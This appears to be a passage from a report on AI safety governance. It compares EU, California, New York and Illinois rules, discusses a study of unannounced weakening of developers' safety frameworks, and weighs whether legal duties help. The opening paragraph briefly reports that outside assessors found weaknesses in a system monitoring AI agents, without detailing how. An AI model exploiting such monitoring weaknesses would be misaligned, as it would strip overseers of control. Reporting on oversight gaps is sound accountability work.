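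Publishing a fault does not ensure that the company fixes it. Bot Mutiny describes another exercise, in which METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. An agreement with an outside assessor should therefore specify who will check the repairs, and by when.

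### What the law requires

Anthropic chose to have these reviews and negotiated their terms. Legal duties apply to developers that would not volunteer:

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main documents | A safety framework, and a model report for each of the most capable models | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
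| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

The EU Code is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act, which is the source of the fines. The full duties in California and New York apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

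In California, these developers must publish their report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. These rules address some gaps in earlier practice, such as a report that appeared three months after launch, though companies can still argue about what counts as a substantial modification. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from models they use internally.

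California's law, though, mostly requires documents and does not set a standard for the evidence in them. Developers must explain how they test for dangerous abilities, but they choose the tests, the elicitation and the thresholds. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks. This penalty gives them a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to break. New York's law takes much the same approach.

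The EU Code sets higher standards for evidence than California does, but fewer people get to see that evidence. Signatories commit to rigorous evaluations that others could reproduce, and to elicitation that matches what a capable attacker could manage. They must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. For each relevant evaluation, they send the AI Office at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The public may get only a summary.

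Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, in addition to producing a safety document. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law with such an audit requirement. The value of the audits will depend on the standard auditors use. If they check a developer only against its own framework, they can establish whether it kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

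Six companies have promised to act sooner. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that the White House had announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The announcement follows a voluntary accord from September. Anthropic says that under the accord companies would work with external "auditors or evaluators", so a company could hire someone to test its models and never let anyone examine its procedures. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.

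### Changes that developers did not announce

An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety framework needs to know which version applied and what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and each company's own account of its revisions, then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

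A change counted as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequences. Replacing "must" with "may" would count, and so would deleting a test from the required list. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The change was identified in some accounts, only hinted at in others and missing from the rest.

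If $S$ is the number of changes that the account left out, $P$ the number it identified only in part, and $M$ all material changes, the two rates of silent revision are

$$\text{strict} = \frac{S+P}{M}, \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Companies clearly announced 36% of material changes, partly announced 34% and did not mention 30%. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as silence, was 64%, and the lenient rate was 30%. Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict measure, companies were silent about 70% of the changes that weakened commitments and 52% of those that strengthened them.

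These figures depend on many judgements. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, although Anthropic was one of the companies studied. Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, but no other person coded them independently. When a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, the rules counted it as a weakening, which raises the share of weakenings. The strict rate's 95% confidence interval, 59% to 69%, is probably too narrow because changes within one revision are not independent.

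By the lenient rate, which avoids some of these difficulties, companies still failed to mention nearly a third of the changes even in general terms. They had also replaced nine files with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two readers could have different documents with the same name.

The simplest remedy is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every addition and deletion. Anthropic has published one for each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five. A reader who relied only on the company's written summary would have missed two of them by the strict measure. A redline does not show which changes matter, so readers also need a list of those.

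Neither California law nor the EU Code currently requires developers to list every commitment they change. In California, developers must publish a materially modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Signatories of the EU Code must send each update to the AI Office. A developer could therefore write a persuasive justification for two changes and not mention a third.

### Do legal duties help?

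The main argument for legal duties is that publicity doesn't work on companies that don't mind looking bad, such as xAI when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Zhu found that xAI also hadn't explained any of the four revisions to its framework. A law can make such omissions punishable and set a minimum for every large developer. It also gives outsiders a specific requirement to base complaints on, as the Midas Project did over OpenAI's Astra models.

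California's law may already have changed what companies write. In December 2025, just before it took effect, Anthropic introduced a separate compliance framework. In it, the company promises to list and justify changes within 30 days of a material update, in nearly the same words as the statute. The timing suggests that the law prompted the framework. But Anthropic was already publishing more than most companies, so its example is weak evidence of how the law affects unwilling ones.

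The same document also supports the objection that legal duties encourage box-ticking. It lists in detail what Anthropic says it changed across four versions, but the three earlier versions are no longer on the site that hosts it, so readers can't check whether the list is right. The PLOS ONE trial of the ARRIVE checklist supports the objection too, but nobody at the journal compared the forms with the papers, so the trial is as much a reason to add inspection and penalties as to avoid rules.

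Rules can also become outdated. The EU and California both decide which models to cover partly by how much computing was used to train them, but developers may later produce models with dangerous abilities using much less. California has told a state department to review its definitions every year, which helps only if legislators act on the advice. Audits become outdated even faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to the model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that each audit state the conditions under which it stops being valid. On that view, an annual audit like the one in Illinois needs extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

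The remaining objection is that lawyers will cut reports down to what the law requires, since any further detail might be used against the company. Copyright lawsuits have already discouraged developers from describing their training data. Legal caution could also explain why the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differ, but nothing shows that it does. Nobody seems to have compared model reports from before and after California's law to see whether they became shorter or vaguer.

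Legal liability can also push companies to disclose more. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Its warning that it might soon cross that threshold appeared in a securities filing, where a company can be sued for leaving out a risk that matters to investors.
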